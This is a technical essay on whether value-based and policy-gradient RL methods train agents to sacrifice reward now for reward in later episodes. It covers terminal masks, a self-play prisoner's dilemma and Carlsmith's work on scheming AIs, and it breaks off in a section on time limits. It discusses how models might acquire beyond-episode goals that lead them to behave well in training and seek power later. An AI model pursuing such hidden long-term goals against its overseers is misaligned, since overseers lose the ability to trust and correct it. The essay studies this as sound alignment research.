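# Planning across episodes in value-based and policy-gradient reinforcement learning

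## Episodes, returns and the two ways of learning from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trying them out and receiving numerical rewards. Training is usually divided into episodes, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. A trained agent sometimes gives up reward in one episode and collects more in a later one, although people usually expect it to maximize reward only in the current episode. Whether this happens depends on fairly small details of how an algorithm turns rewards into changes in the agent.

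Value-based methods learn estimates of future reward and choose the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods directly make well-rewarded actions more likely and, at least in their simplest form, don't learn such estimates. One might suspect that value-based methods more readily account for rewards after an episode ends. Testing this requires some definitions and two formulas.

### States, rewards and returns

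The agent is the system that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step, the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment produces a reward r (a single number) and a next state s′. The agent's policy π is its rule for picking actions. Policies are often random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of picking action a in state s.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, works through an example with three states in a line, which can be pictured as three squares in a column. The agent can move up or down, and it earns 1 for stepping out at the bottom, which ends the episode. Every other move along the column earns 0.

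The return is the total reward from some point onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … (up to the end of the episode)

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight down from the top square gets rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, so with γ = 0.95 the interaction lasts about twenty steps on average. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and *Reinforcement Learning* calls such an agent "completely myopic".

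An episode ends when the environment reaches a terminal state. A new one then starts from a fresh initial state, and the agent typically clears its memory. By convention, the return after the terminal state is zero. The textbook formulation also assumes that each episode begins independently of how the last one ended. Cross-episode effects become possible when that assumption is false.

The discount factor and the episode boundary both limit how far ahead an agent looks, but the discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, while the boundary excludes everything after it. An agent with γ = 1 can weigh the last step of a long game as heavily as the first and still give no weight to the next game. In several of the best-known examples, each episode is one step long, so γ = 0 and a hard boundary are nearly equivalent mathematically.

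### Q-learning, bootstrapping and the terminal mask

Q-learning, the standard value-based method, keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), one for each pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the algorithm moves one entry towards a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [target − Q(s, a)]

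The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Shen (2023), in the MIT lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning Cont'd*, explains that α smooths the updates, since one observed reward and next state are only a sample of what could have happened and the old estimate should keep some weight. The agent chooses actions by the ε-greedy rule: it usually takes the one with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one so that it keeps trying the alternatives. If the agent keeps visiting every pair and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, the table converges to the correct values. The proof also requires that the state the agent observes contain everything relevant to what comes next, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can't observe the lasting effects of its own past actions.

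The target contains another entry from the same table. Updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping, and it allows a distant reward to affect the estimates for earlier steps. In the three-square example, the table starts at zero and α is in effect 1, so each update replaces an entry with its target. In the first episode, the agent eventually steps out at the bottom, and the entry for "down" in the bottom square becomes 1. In the second episode, the agent moves down from the middle square, and the target there is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third episode, the target for the top square is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The effect of the reward moves back one square per episode, although the agent never stores a whole walk in memory.

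Left alone, this process has no reason to stop at the start of an episode. What stops it is the terminal mask, a rule that sets the value of whatever follows the end to zero:

target = r + γ (1 − d) max Q(s′, a′), where d = 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise

The target on the last step is then the reward alone. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto get the same effect by imagining that each episode ends in an absorbing state that yields zero reward forever. Some pseudocode leaves the mask implicit, which works as long as the terminal state has its own table entry that stays at zero. It fails if the code uses the first state of the next episode as s′ without a mask.

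Suppose that happens in the three-square example, with every new episode starting at the top. The target for stepping out at the bottom rises from 1 to 1 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 1.729, because the top square of the next episode already has a value. That raises the estimates further up, which raises the target again, until the estimate for stepping out settles at 1 / (1 − 0.9³), or about 3.69. This is the discounted value of walking down the column forever. The estimates now carry reward back across the boundary, but the agent behaves as before, since moving down is still best and nothing about one walk affects the next. If the way the agent left one episode changed what it found in the next, the unmasked target would include that difference, and the agent's choices could change.

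When γ = 0, the target is just r, so there is no bootstrapping and the mask has no effect. The most cited evidence that value-based learning can favour later episodes comes from Q-learning with γ = 0, in a test where an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The cooperation in that test therefore did not come from bootstrapping across an episode boundary.

### REINFORCE and actor-critic methods

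A policy-gradient method represents the policy by adjustable parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network. Shen gives the idea in plain words: run the policy for a while, find the actions that led to good return, and increase their likelihood. REINFORCE, the simplest version, does this with one line:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a|s)

Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) makes the action just taken more likely. The return G that followed scales the move, and a negative return reverses it. The logarithm lets the gradient of expected return be written as an average over the actions the policy would take. For a single decision in which action a brings return G(a), the expected return is Σ π(a) G(a) and its gradient is Σ G(a) ∇π(a). Because ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ log π(a), that gradient equals the average of G(a) ∇ log π(a) over the policy's actions. Each REINFORCE step is therefore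 a noisy sample of the true gradient of expected return.

Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change the average update. The constant multiplies the average of ∇ log π(a), which equals the gradient of the sum of all the action probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. A reward that the agent receives whatever it does therefore makes the updates noisier without changing their average.

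REINFORCE does not bootstrap. It waits for the actual return, a sum of rewards that ends where the programmer ends it, so later episodes count only if someone adds their rewards to the sum. Q-learning uses a single term to estimate the whole remaining future, and the programmer must set that term to zero at the end of an episode to exclude later ones. This is the best structural reason to suspect value-based methods in particular of planning across episodes, but it is limited because a correctly masked Q-learner can't bootstrap from the next episode either.

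An actor-critic method combines the two. The policy, called the actor, learns by policy gradient, and a learned value estimate, called the critic, replaces part or all of the observed return in the actor's update. Critics commonly learn by bootstrapping, so the terminal mask matters for them too, even though actor-critic is classed as a policy-gradient method.

### One for today or ten for tomorrow

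Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, offers a small example that isolates the question. Each day an agent either takes +1 reward for itself or gives +10 to the next day's agent. The designer has decided to call a day an episode. The day's reward depends on what yesterday's agent did as well as on today's choice:

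| | Takes today | Gives today |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's agent took | 1 | 0 |
| Yesterday's agent gave | 11 | 10 |

In either row, taking is worth exactly 1 more than giving. Over many days, though, an agent that always gives averages close to 10 a day, and one that always takes gets 1. If the agent maximized a return that included later days, with discount γ per day, it would give whenever 10γ exceeded 1, so any γ above 0.1 would be enough. Will training push the agent towards giving?

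Carlsmith doubts the argument that training over many days must reinforce a willingness to sacrifice today's reward for tomorrow's. According to that argument, agents that make this trade end up with far more reward than agents that don't, so whatever patterns inside them lead to the trade should be reinforced overall. His understanding, which he describes as "too-hazy" and credits to conversations with people who know more about reinforcement learning, is that at least some algorithms can confine the training pressure to a single day, even when the agent is able to make the trade.

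For REINFORCE with a one-day return, the arithmetic supports him, at least on average. Suppose one parameter sets the probability of taking through a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve, the probability starts at 50%, and α = 0.1. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 after taking and −0.5 after giving. If yesterday's agent took, taking moves the parameter by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.05 and giving doesn't move it, so the average step is +0.025 towards taking. If yesterday's agent gave, the steps are much bigger: 0.1 × 11 × 0.5 = +0.55 after taking, and 0.1 × 10 × (−0.5) = −0.5 after giving. The average is again +0.025. The ten inherited points cancel because today's agent gets them whether it takes or gives.

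However, the formula doesn't require that result. If the return covers two days, the ten points are credited to the choice to give them, and the average step makes giving more likely.

### The designer's episode and the incentivized episode

Carlsmith uses the example to distinguish two meanings of "episode". One is the intuitive episode, a natural-seeming unit of time, such as the day in this example or a game of chess. The designer has decided to call this unit an episode and gives reward at the end of it.

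He calls the other the incentivized episode. Roughly, it is the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. The test is whether consequences at that distance causally influence the updates to the policy. He gives the example of training that runs from 1 January to 1 July. The incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because no update made in that period could have responded to anything later, but it may be much shorter.

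What designers call an episode often coincides with the incentivized episode, because designers tend to draw the line where they give reward, where the environment resets, or where actions have no obvious way of affecting what comes next. But calling a day an episode doesn't make it the incentivized episode. In the worked example above, the designer called one day an episode throughout, but the incentivized episode lasted one day under the one-day return and two days under the two-day return. Carlsmith concedes that the incentivized episode is hard to measure and hard to define exactly. He recommends looking closely at the details of the training process and running experiments, which seems right, since it is easy to misjudge which consequences affect an update.

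Carlsmith's definition also deliberately excludes the influence of predicted outcomes. Suppose a human supervisor is very good at predicting how a model's action will turn out months later, and rewards the action today based on that prediction. The update in a sense reflects the distant future, but the future has not caused it, so Carlsmith does not count this as lengthening the incentivized episode. He notes that it is still one way to train a system with long horizons using short episodes.

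### Behaviour, goals and pressure

An agent in the daily example that gives on most days shows non-myopic behaviour, because it accepts less reward in the current episode and gains more in later ones. This term describes what the agent does, whatever the cause. Cross-episode planning is narrower and means that the agent chooses the action for its effect on later reward, through a value estimate or a gradient that reflects that effect. An agent might give every day because its estimate for giving includes tomorrow's ten points. The same actions could also result from an error in the estimate that happens to favour giving, or from starting parameters that favoured giving and that training has not yet corrected.

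*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides useful terms for the difference between behaviour that would raise an agent's performance and behaviour the agent learns. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and experience, the learner would pick up the behaviour at a better than chance rate, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. Their example is a system that recommends articles and scores well when it predicts users' clicks. If some users are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive the rest away, but a short-sighted algorithm may never act on it. Failure to pursue an incentive is weak evidence that it is hidden, since the learner may lack capacity or training. Krueger and colleagues therefore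 built very simple environments, in which they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. Even when an incentive is hidden, the learner may still show the behaviour by accident.

Training can also produce a long-term goal without applying any pressure toward one. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could come out with the goal of maximizing gold coins over all time. During training, a model with that goal might earn exactly as much reward as one with the ten-minute goal, and the model might learn it for some other reason, such as its being simpler to represent. In that case, no update would have corrected a model that ignored everything after ten minutes, because it would have earned the same reward.

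Carlsmith acknowledges that the line blurs in some cases. A company might reward a model in the short term for actions that seem likely to maximize profit over many years, and with good enough oversight, the policy that earns the most reward might be one that really aims at long-term profit. Carlsmith accepts that training pushes towards the long-term goal in this case, but still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because it extends past anything that could have caused an update. Much of the worry about language models is about such goals, and showing that a model has one requires a different kind of evidence from showing that an agent learned to give because giving raised the number in its update.

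### What a cross-episode effect requires

Training can favour an action because of its effect on a later episode only if something persists from one episode to the next and the learning signal reflects that effect.

Whether the effects of an agent's actions persist across episodes depends on the set-up. In the daily example, the ten points carry over. In the recommender example, the changed population of users carries over, and in another set-up it could be a file that one run leaves on a disk for the next to find. If a full reset wipes out everything the agent's actions changed, no action can raise reward after the reset, and the incentive that Krueger and colleagues describe is absent. The three-square column resets in this way, so removing the terminal mask there inflated the estimates but did not change behaviour.

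A learning algorithm can register a benefit that crosses episodes in several ways. A value estimate can carry later reward back across the episode boundary if the mask is missing. A return can add up rewards from several episodes, or a selection process can compare whole agents after many episodes and keep the ones that did best. A less obvious route needs no weight on future reward. If an agent that gives today probably also gave yesterday, then days of giving tend to begin with ten points inherited from the day before. An algorithm that averages the reward on days of giving will credit that day's action with points that came from an earlier one.

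A designer can try to prevent cross-episode effects by removing either condition. Properly resetting the environment removes persistence. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues propose, leaves persistence in place but rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that the ten points one learner leaves behind are added to another learner's reward.

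## Policy gradient in a prisoner's dilemma against its own past

When an action affects the next episode, whether training responds to that effect depends on the learning algorithm. Krueger and colleagues devised a small test of this based on the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, the self-play dilemma, a single agent plays against its own previous action.

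Each step consists of one action and one reward, and the learner puts no weight on later rewards, so each step is in effect an episode of its own. Only the previous action carries over, and the agent can't observe it. The reward is

reward = I(previous = C) − ½ I(now = C) − ½

where C means cooperate, D means defect, and I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Cooperating therefore costs the agent ½ now and adds 1 to its reward on the next step.

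| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | ½ | 0 |

This game has the same structure as the daily choice between one point and ten, but with a smaller prize. An agent that discounted the next step by γ would cooperate whenever γ exceeded ½. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −½, the lowest possible long-run average.

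Krueger and colleagues test whether a learner that is supposed to be short-sighted really is. A short-sighted learner gains nothing by changing the situations it will face later, so a learner passes the test by defecting. It fails if it cooperates more often than it defects.

The agent's policy has one parameter, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues drew the parameter's starting value from a standard normal distribution, so about 95% of agents began with a chance of cooperating between 12% and 88%. They trained the agents with REINFORCE at γ = 0, with learning rates between 0.01 and 1. These plain learners passed the test. The incentive to cooperate was present throughout, but Krueger and colleagues report that it was "almost never revealed".

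They also tested a supervised-learning counterpart, where a model predicts two numbers that both average zero. The best prediction is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one removes the noise from the other on the next step, which reduces later error. Ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to do this either.

### Why the plain learner defects

Let p be the probability of cooperating. If p stays fixed, the previous action was also C with probability p, so the long-run average reward is

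p − p/2 − ½ = (p − 1)/2

The long-run average is −q/2, where q = 1 − p is the probability of defecting. It increases with p at a rate of ½, so an algorithm that performed gradient ascent on it would end up always cooperating.

REINFORCE goes the other way. Let x be the parameter, with p as its sigmoid. (Krueger and colleagues give the sigmoid the opposite sign, which changes nothing.) The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p after cooperating and −p after defecting. Leaving out the learning rate, the average update is:

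- after a defection: p × (−1) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−½) × (−p) = −½ p(1 − p)
- after a cooperation: p × 0 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × ½ × (−p) = −½ p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid. The policy gradient with respect to p is −½ in both cases, which is 1 less than the long-run slope.

That 1 is the benefit that the present step inherits from the previous action. The long-run average includes it because an agent with a higher p was also more likely to have cooperated one step earlier. It cancels in the REINFORCE update, as the ten inherited points did in the daily example, because the agent draws its present action without seeing the previous one, which makes the two actions independent for given parameters. Q-learning with no weight on the future does not guarantee this cancellation.

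Most individual updates can move the agent towards cooperation even when the average update moves it towards defection. An agent that cooperates 10% of the time and defected on the last step has a 90% chance of defecting again and getting −½. Because that reward is negative, the update makes defecting slightly less likely, and x rises by 0.05α. The other 10% of the time, the agent cooperates and gets −1, and x falls by 0.9α. The average change in x is 0.9 × 0.05α − 0.1 × 0.9α = −0.045α, which is towards defection.

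Learning can also be slow. An agent that followed the average update with α = 0.1 would need about 270 steps to go from cooperating 50% of the time to 10%. With α = 0.01, it would need about 2,200 steps to go from 88% to 50%. Slow learners that happened to start out cooperative may explain the "almost" in "almost never", though that is a guess.

The derivation requires the agent to draw each action from the policy it is updating, and the update to use only the reward from that step. Any baseline subtracted from the reward to reduce noise must not depend on the present action. The parameters can change from one update to the next, because both kinds of history give the same average update, though the long-run formula does assume a constant p. Letting the agent see its previous action wouldn't change the answer, since defecting is ½ better in both rows of the table. A critic whose estimates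 include the next step's reward would change it, because the missing point could re-enter the update through those estimates.

The immediate penalty for cooperating does not have to be exactly ½. Krueger and colleagues write the term for the present action as β I(now = C), with β = −½ in the main experiment. The one-step slope is β and the long-run slope is 1 + β. The test puts present and future reward in conflict only when β lies between −1 and 0, where the two slopes have opposite signs. Krueger and colleagues also tried β at zero and above, where cooperating does not reduce the present reward, to help distinguish a real bias towards later reward from randomness or poor optimization.

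### Letting the return cover more steps

Policy gradients are not short-sighted by nature, and the same arithmetic shows when they stop being so here. Suppose the programmer divides the run into blocks of T steps, adds up the rewards in each block, and credits every action in the block with the total. Each of the T actions costs ½. Each action except the last also adds 1 to a reward inside the block, while the last action's benefit falls into the next block, where it doesn't count. The slope for a block is

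(T − 1) − T/2 = (T − 2)/2

At T = 1 this gives the earlier slope of −½. At T = 2 the immediate losses from cooperating and the later gain cancel, so the average update is zero and only noise changes the policy. From T = 3 onward, the average update favours cooperation. At T = 100 the slope is 49, or 0.49 per step, which is close to the long-run value.

The break-even point comes from cutting the run into blocks. If each action instead got credit for its own reward and the next one, no benefit would fall outside the window, and the slope per action would be +½ even with two steps. In a control run by Krueger and colleagues, a second layer of REINFORCE trained on reward summed over T steps led to cooperation only when T was above 1. This fits the calculation, although the calculation predicts indifference at T = 2. Policy gradients can therefore learn to make the sacrifice without value estimates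 or bootstrapping when their return spans several episodes.

### What the usual update optimizes

The argument so far depends on a policy gradient following the slope of expected return. This is true for one-step episodes, but Nota and Thomas (2019) showed in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that it is often false for longer episodes with a discount factor.

The correct gradient of discounted return contains the discount factor twice. It appears inside the return that follows each action, and again as an outer factor γᵗ, which shrinks the update for an action taken t steps into the episode. Most programmers keep the inner discount and drop the outer one. Nota and Thomas checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, and found that all of them omit the outer factor. Only one of the eight papers behind those algorithms mentions the omission.

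Nota and Thomas prove that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, an agent must make the right choice twice in a row to earn a reward of 1, and each choice has its own parameter. If the updates were the gradient of some function, the first parameter would affect the second's update exactly as much as the second affects the first's. Here one effect is γ times the other, so no such function exists when γ is below 1. They note that an update can still converge without following a gradient, as a standard method for learning value estimates does under known conditions.

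Another of Nota and Thomas's examples is closer to the self-play dilemma. The discount factor γ is zero, and a single parameter p sets the probability of picking action A in every state. On the first step, A earns +1 and the alternative −1. On the second, A earns −2 and the alternative +2, but A then leads to a reward of 100 and the alternative to a loss of 100. Always choosing A is better, since it earns 99 in total, against −99 for never choosing it, and it also earns more on the first step. But because γ = 0, the second step's update reflects only the −2 and the +2. This update is twice as large as the first step's and pushes p the other way, so the agent learns never to choose A. They attribute the failure to an update that ignores how the policy changes which states the agent reaches.

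The self-play learner's update leaves out the same effect, but it does have an objective. Its slope of −½ is the slope of −p/2, the reward with the inherited point held fixed. Dropping the outer discount factor doesn't change the update's direction here, because every step has the same slope. The whole run could also be treated as a single long episode. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of undiscounted return. On that reading, the bias in the self-play dilemma is −1, which turns a slope of +½ into −½.

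The self-play dilemma also violates an assumption of the standard theory. Nota and Thomas, like most of the field, assume that the environment, including the distribution of starting states, does not depend on the policy's parameters. In the self-play dilemma, each one-step episode starts in the "cooperated" state with probability p. The missing +1 is the effect of p on that starting state, and a one-step policy gradient has no term for it.

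Recent work on performative reinforcement learning puts such a term back. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy in use, and separates two kinds of solution. A performatively optimal policy earns the most in the environment it creates. Earlier work settled for a performatively stable policy, which researchers reach by retraining repeatedly while holding the environment fixed during each round. In the self-play dilemma, the reward is p′ − p/2 − ½, where p′ is the probability that the previous action was C. If p′ is fixed, the best p is 0, so always defecting is stable, but if p′ has to equal p, the best p is 1, so always cooperating is performatively optimal. Researchers in performative reinforcement learning regard stopping at the stable policy as a shortcoming to fix,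 whereas Krueger and colleagues count it as passing their test.

### Would cooperative policies persist anyway?

One might object that the derivation considers only single updates and misses their long-run effects. A policy whose actions raise its later reward will keep doing well, so training should leave it unchanged, and the policies that remain at the end should be the ones that acted this way. Carlsmith doubts a similar argument in the daily example.

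A commenter named Ofer proposed a thought experiment in the discussion under Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), a forum post about training question-answering systems safely. In it, a learning algorithm leaves a model unchanged if the model achieves an episode's goal, and completely randomizes the model's parameters if it doesn't. After a long enough run, we should expect a model that succeeds in every future episode, if such a model exists.

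His algorithm would settle on cooperation in the self-play dilemma. Suppose the only policies are "always cooperate" and "always defect", and the algorithm redraws the policy whenever the reward is negative. A defector may get ½ once, but on the next step it gets −½ and is redrawn. A cooperator that follows a defection gets −1 and is also redrawn. If the new draw is another cooperator, it gets 0 on every step from then on, so the algorithm keeps it. The algorithm reaches this result using only one step's reward at a time, so a one-step reward does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

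Wei Dai replied that gradient descent seems different. The gradient computed on a single episode should lead away from parameters that do worse in that episode in order to do better in later ones. Ofer agreed that his reasoning didn't apply to gradient descent. He still thought it applied to evolutionary algorithms, but two months later he added a note that it didn't seem to apply to common practical algorithms. (Selection among a population of learners raises complications of its own.)

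The reward table supports Wei Dai's point. REINFORCE makes the action just taken more likely; it doesn't preserve a policy because that policy earned a high reward. The highest reward in the table, ½, goes to an agent that defects after cooperating, so past cooperation gives the agent its most highly rewarded opportunity to learn to defect. The earlier cooperation did, in a sense, earn that ½, but the update never credits it.

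Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the same thread that Ofer's algorithm isn't really episodic, because it optimizes total performance and in effect ignores the boundaries between episodes. He defined an episodic algorithm as one that optimizes performance within an episode while treating the starting conditions as fixed, as REINFORCE does with the inherited point. Wei Dai objected that Ofer's algorithm also seems to look only at the current episode, and that he had to simulate it in his head before he saw the problem. He asked whether there was a shortcut. Christiano didn't know of a mechanical test, but suggested asking whether the algorithm is more likely to produce policies that take actions leading to high reward in future episodes. He thought the answer was clearly yes for Ofer's algorithm, since any policy that lasts must do that. He saw no obvious mechanism for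 this in normal reinforcement learning, but said one can't be sure until someone proves that the algorithm converges to optimizing reward per episode.

Christiano added that most algorithms in use are known to converge to this, at least roughly. Given Nota and Thomas's counterexamples, that seems too strong for discounted policy gradients. The counterexamples involve credit misassigned within an episode, so they don't undermine his narrower claim that these algorithms usually don't optimize across episode boundaries.

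Some of the protection comes from how the algorithm assigns credit. In a comment on his forum post *IID vs Myopia*, which discusses how to define short-sighted learning, Abram Demski points out that a learner's long history of actions and feedback doesn't show which feedback belongs to which action. The usual fix, which he calls a myopic assumption, is to assume that each piece of feedback concerns whatever the system was running at the time. In the self-play dilemma, part of each reward belongs to the previous action, so this assumption is wrong on every step, but it is also what makes the plain learner pass.

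An agent could still care about later episodes for some other reason. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested in Wei Dai's thread that training might produce far-sighted agents without rewarding far-sightedness, because such agents may be simpler or easier for training to find. Wei Dai doubted this. He thought a network probably has parameters that control how far ahead it looks, and that gradient descent would keep adjusting them until the agent was fully short-sighted. Hubinger answered that current reinforcement learning applies the discount factor only between steps within an episode, and that an agent whose episodes have messy boundaries might naturally keep applying it across them.

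The self-play dilemma can't settle this disagreement. Its agent has a single parameter and no sequence of steps within an episode over which it could learn to look ahead. Cooperation also always lowers its immediate reward by ½, so every update has something to correct. There is no equivalent of this −½ slope when a far-sighted goal doesn't lower reward in training, as with the model that collects gold coins.

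## Value learning that bootstraps past the end of an episode

A learning algorithm can train an agent to take later episodes into account, even if the agent doesn't pick up long-term goals by accident. This can happen when the update target has no terminal mask and includes the value of the next episode's first state. The agent then ranks its actions partly by their estimated effects after the current episode ends, which is planning in a fairly ordinary sense.

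Removing the mask left behaviour alone in the three-square column, but in the self-play dilemma it can change what the agent does.

### The self-play dilemma with the previous action visible

Suppose that, unlike in the test by Krueger and colleagues, the agent can see its previous action and γ is above zero. The state s is then the previous action, and the next state s′ is the current action. Each step is still its own episode.

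Having cooperated on the last step adds exactly 1 to the present reward and changes nothing else. The best the agent can do from the "cooperated" state is therefore worth 1 more than the best it can do from the "defected" state. An unmasked target multiplies this gap by γ and credits it to cooperation:

Q(s, C) − Q(s, D) = −½ + γ × 1 = γ − ½

With the mask, the target is the reward alone and the difference is −½. The masked learner defects at any γ, while the unmasked learner cooperates whenever γ exceeds ½. At γ = 0.9, the estimates settle at these values:

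| | Defect (masked) | Cooperate (masked) | Defect (unmasked) | Cooperate (unmasked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 | −1.4 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

If the table starts at zero, α = 1, and each sweep updates all four entries at once from the old table, the preference for cooperation appears on the second sweep. The first sweep copies the rewards into the table, so the best entry is ½ after cooperating and −½ after defecting. On the second sweep, an agent that has just defected gets a target of −1 + 0.9 × ½ = −0.55 for cooperating and −½ + 0.9 × (−½) = −0.95 for defecting. Cooperation is ahead by 0.4, and later sweeps change the values but not the gap.

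Now hide the previous action again, but keep γ above zero and leave the mask off. The agent has only one state, so the table has one entry per action, and the unmasked target adds γ times the larger entry to both. Adding the same term to both entries can't separate them, and the gap goes back to −½. (This assumes that the present action carries no information about the previous one, an assumption that can fail for Q-learning even at γ = 0.)

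Some programs use multi-step targets, which add up several observed rewards before turning to an estimate. A two-step target is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ² max Q

The reward r₁ includes the 1 that cooperating now adds to the next step. If the program continues the sum past the episode boundary, the gap is again γ − ½, even though the agent can't see the state it is influencing. The effect comes from an observed reward in a return that spans two episodes, and the bootstrapped estimate contributes nothing to it.

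### The same target in an actor-critic

An actor-critic can make the same trade. Its critic learns a value V(s) for each state, and in the simplest version the actor's update for an action is proportional to

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which measures how much better things went than the critic expected. Take the version of the dilemma with the previous action visible, and suppose the critic has no mask. If the policy cooperates with the same probability whatever it did before, V is 1 higher in the "cooperated" state, and the average error after cooperating is γ − ½ higher than after defecting. If the policy does react to its previous action, the difference becomes

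(γ − ½) / (1 − γk)

where k is how much more likely the agent is to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting. The denominator is always positive when γ is below 1, so the direction of the push depends only on whether γ exceeds ½. With a mask on V(s′), the difference is −½ and the actor learns to defect.

Adding or removing the same factor (1 − d) in the target therefore switches both Q-learning and an actor-critic between defection and cooperation. The target causes this change in behavior, and whether a method is value-based or policy-gradient is not a very good guide to which target it uses.

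PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular policy-gradient algorithm with a critic, has a second place where data from a new episode can enter the learning for the old one. It usually judges an action by adding up the critic's errors on that step and the following ones, with each further step weighted by another factor of γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. According to *The Value of Autoresetting*, a blog post about running many environments in parallel, the error on an episode's last step must use the correct bootstrap value, and the running sum must restart at the boundary so that nothing from the new episode enters the old one.

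A programmer could mask the critic correctly at the end of an episode but still let the sum of errors continue into the next one. In the dilemma with a hidden previous action, the next step's error still contains the reward of 1 that cooperation produced, so the difference between cooperating and defecting is γλ − ½. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this is about 0.44 in favour of cooperating.

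### Ending one episode to reach the next

In the next example, unlike in the dilemma, every episode starts in the same state whatever the agent did before. At the start, the agent can take 1 point and end the episode immediately, or wait and receive 2 points on the fourth step. The discount factor is 0.95.

With the mask, waiting is worth 0.95³ × 2 ≈ 1.71 and ending is worth 1, so the agent waits. Without it, an agent that always ends collects 1 point on every step forever, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. An agent that always waits collects its 1.71 once every four steps, which is worth 1.71 / (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 9.2. The table settles at 20 for ending and about 18.0 for waiting, where the value for waiting is that of waiting once and then ending every later episode. Ending is worth more in both comparisons, so without the mask the agent gives up a point in the current episode to start the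 next one three steps sooner.

Even when a reset wipes out the state, an agent can still have an incentive to act for later episodes, because it can influence when the reset happens. Whether ending episodes sooner earns more depends on whether the designer fixes the number of steps or the number of episodes. Over 1,000 steps, always ending earns 1,000 points and always waiting earns 500. Over 1,000 episodes, always ending still earns 1,000 points, but always waiting earns 2,000.

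The unmasked learner prefers to end the episode at every γ below 1, while the masked learner prefers to wait only when γ is above about 0.79. Below that value both prefer to end the episode, so the missing mask can't be detected from the agent's behavior.

Adding a constant to every step's reward can distinguish the masked learner from the unmasked one. Subtracting 0.3 per step makes the masked learner switch to ending the episode, since ending is now worth 0.70 and waiting about 0.60. The same change lowers both of the unmasked learner's estimates by 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, so its choice stays the same. An agent whose preferences change when a small constant like this is added is probably treating the episode boundary as a real end.

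Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general relation behind this example. He models episodic training as a single endless process in which each terminal state leads into the next episode. He then proves that

reward per episode = reward per step × average episode length

Always ending averages a reward of 1 per step over 1 step, for a total of 1 per episode, while always waiting averages ½ per step over 4 steps, for a total of 2. A policy can therefore be worse per episode and better per step if it shortens its episodes enough. Strictly, Huang's process also spends one step in the terminal state, so the episodes are 2 and 5 steps long and the rewards per step are 0.5 and 0.4. If the reset took two steps, the policies would tie at ⅓ per step, and if it took longer, waiting would be better both per step and per episode.

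An agent trained on one endless stream of experience can still learn to maximize reward per episode rather than reward over the whole stream. In Huang's model, the discount factor depends on the state and is 1 everywhere except in terminal states, where it is 0. This zero has the same effect as the terminal mask, so the objective is exactly reward per episode.

He also derives an exact policy gradient for that objective. The average episode length scales the whole gradient without changing its direction, so it doesn't by itself push the agent towards shorter episodes, but it can affect the step size. In an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average episode became about seven times longer during training, and an estimator that left out this factor became badly biased.

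Huang's results require that every policy have a finite average episode length and that each new episode start from the same distribution whatever the agent did before. Under these conditions, he proves that every policy has a unique long-run distribution over states, which researchers usually assume for tasks without episodes. The second condition holds in the waiting example but not in the self-play dilemma. Where it holds, an agent can affect later episodes only by changing when they begin.

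### Stopping at a time limit

Often an episode ends only because the programmer stopped it. A simulated robot that has learned to walk could go on forever, so the programmer resets it after, say, 1,000 steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that the right target at such a cut-off depends on the task.

If the task really does last a fixed time, the limit is a true end. The target on the last step is then the reward alone, and the agent should be able to observe how much time remains. But if the limit is only there to give the agent more varied experience, the target should include the value of the last state it reached:

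target = r + γ max Q(s_last, a′)

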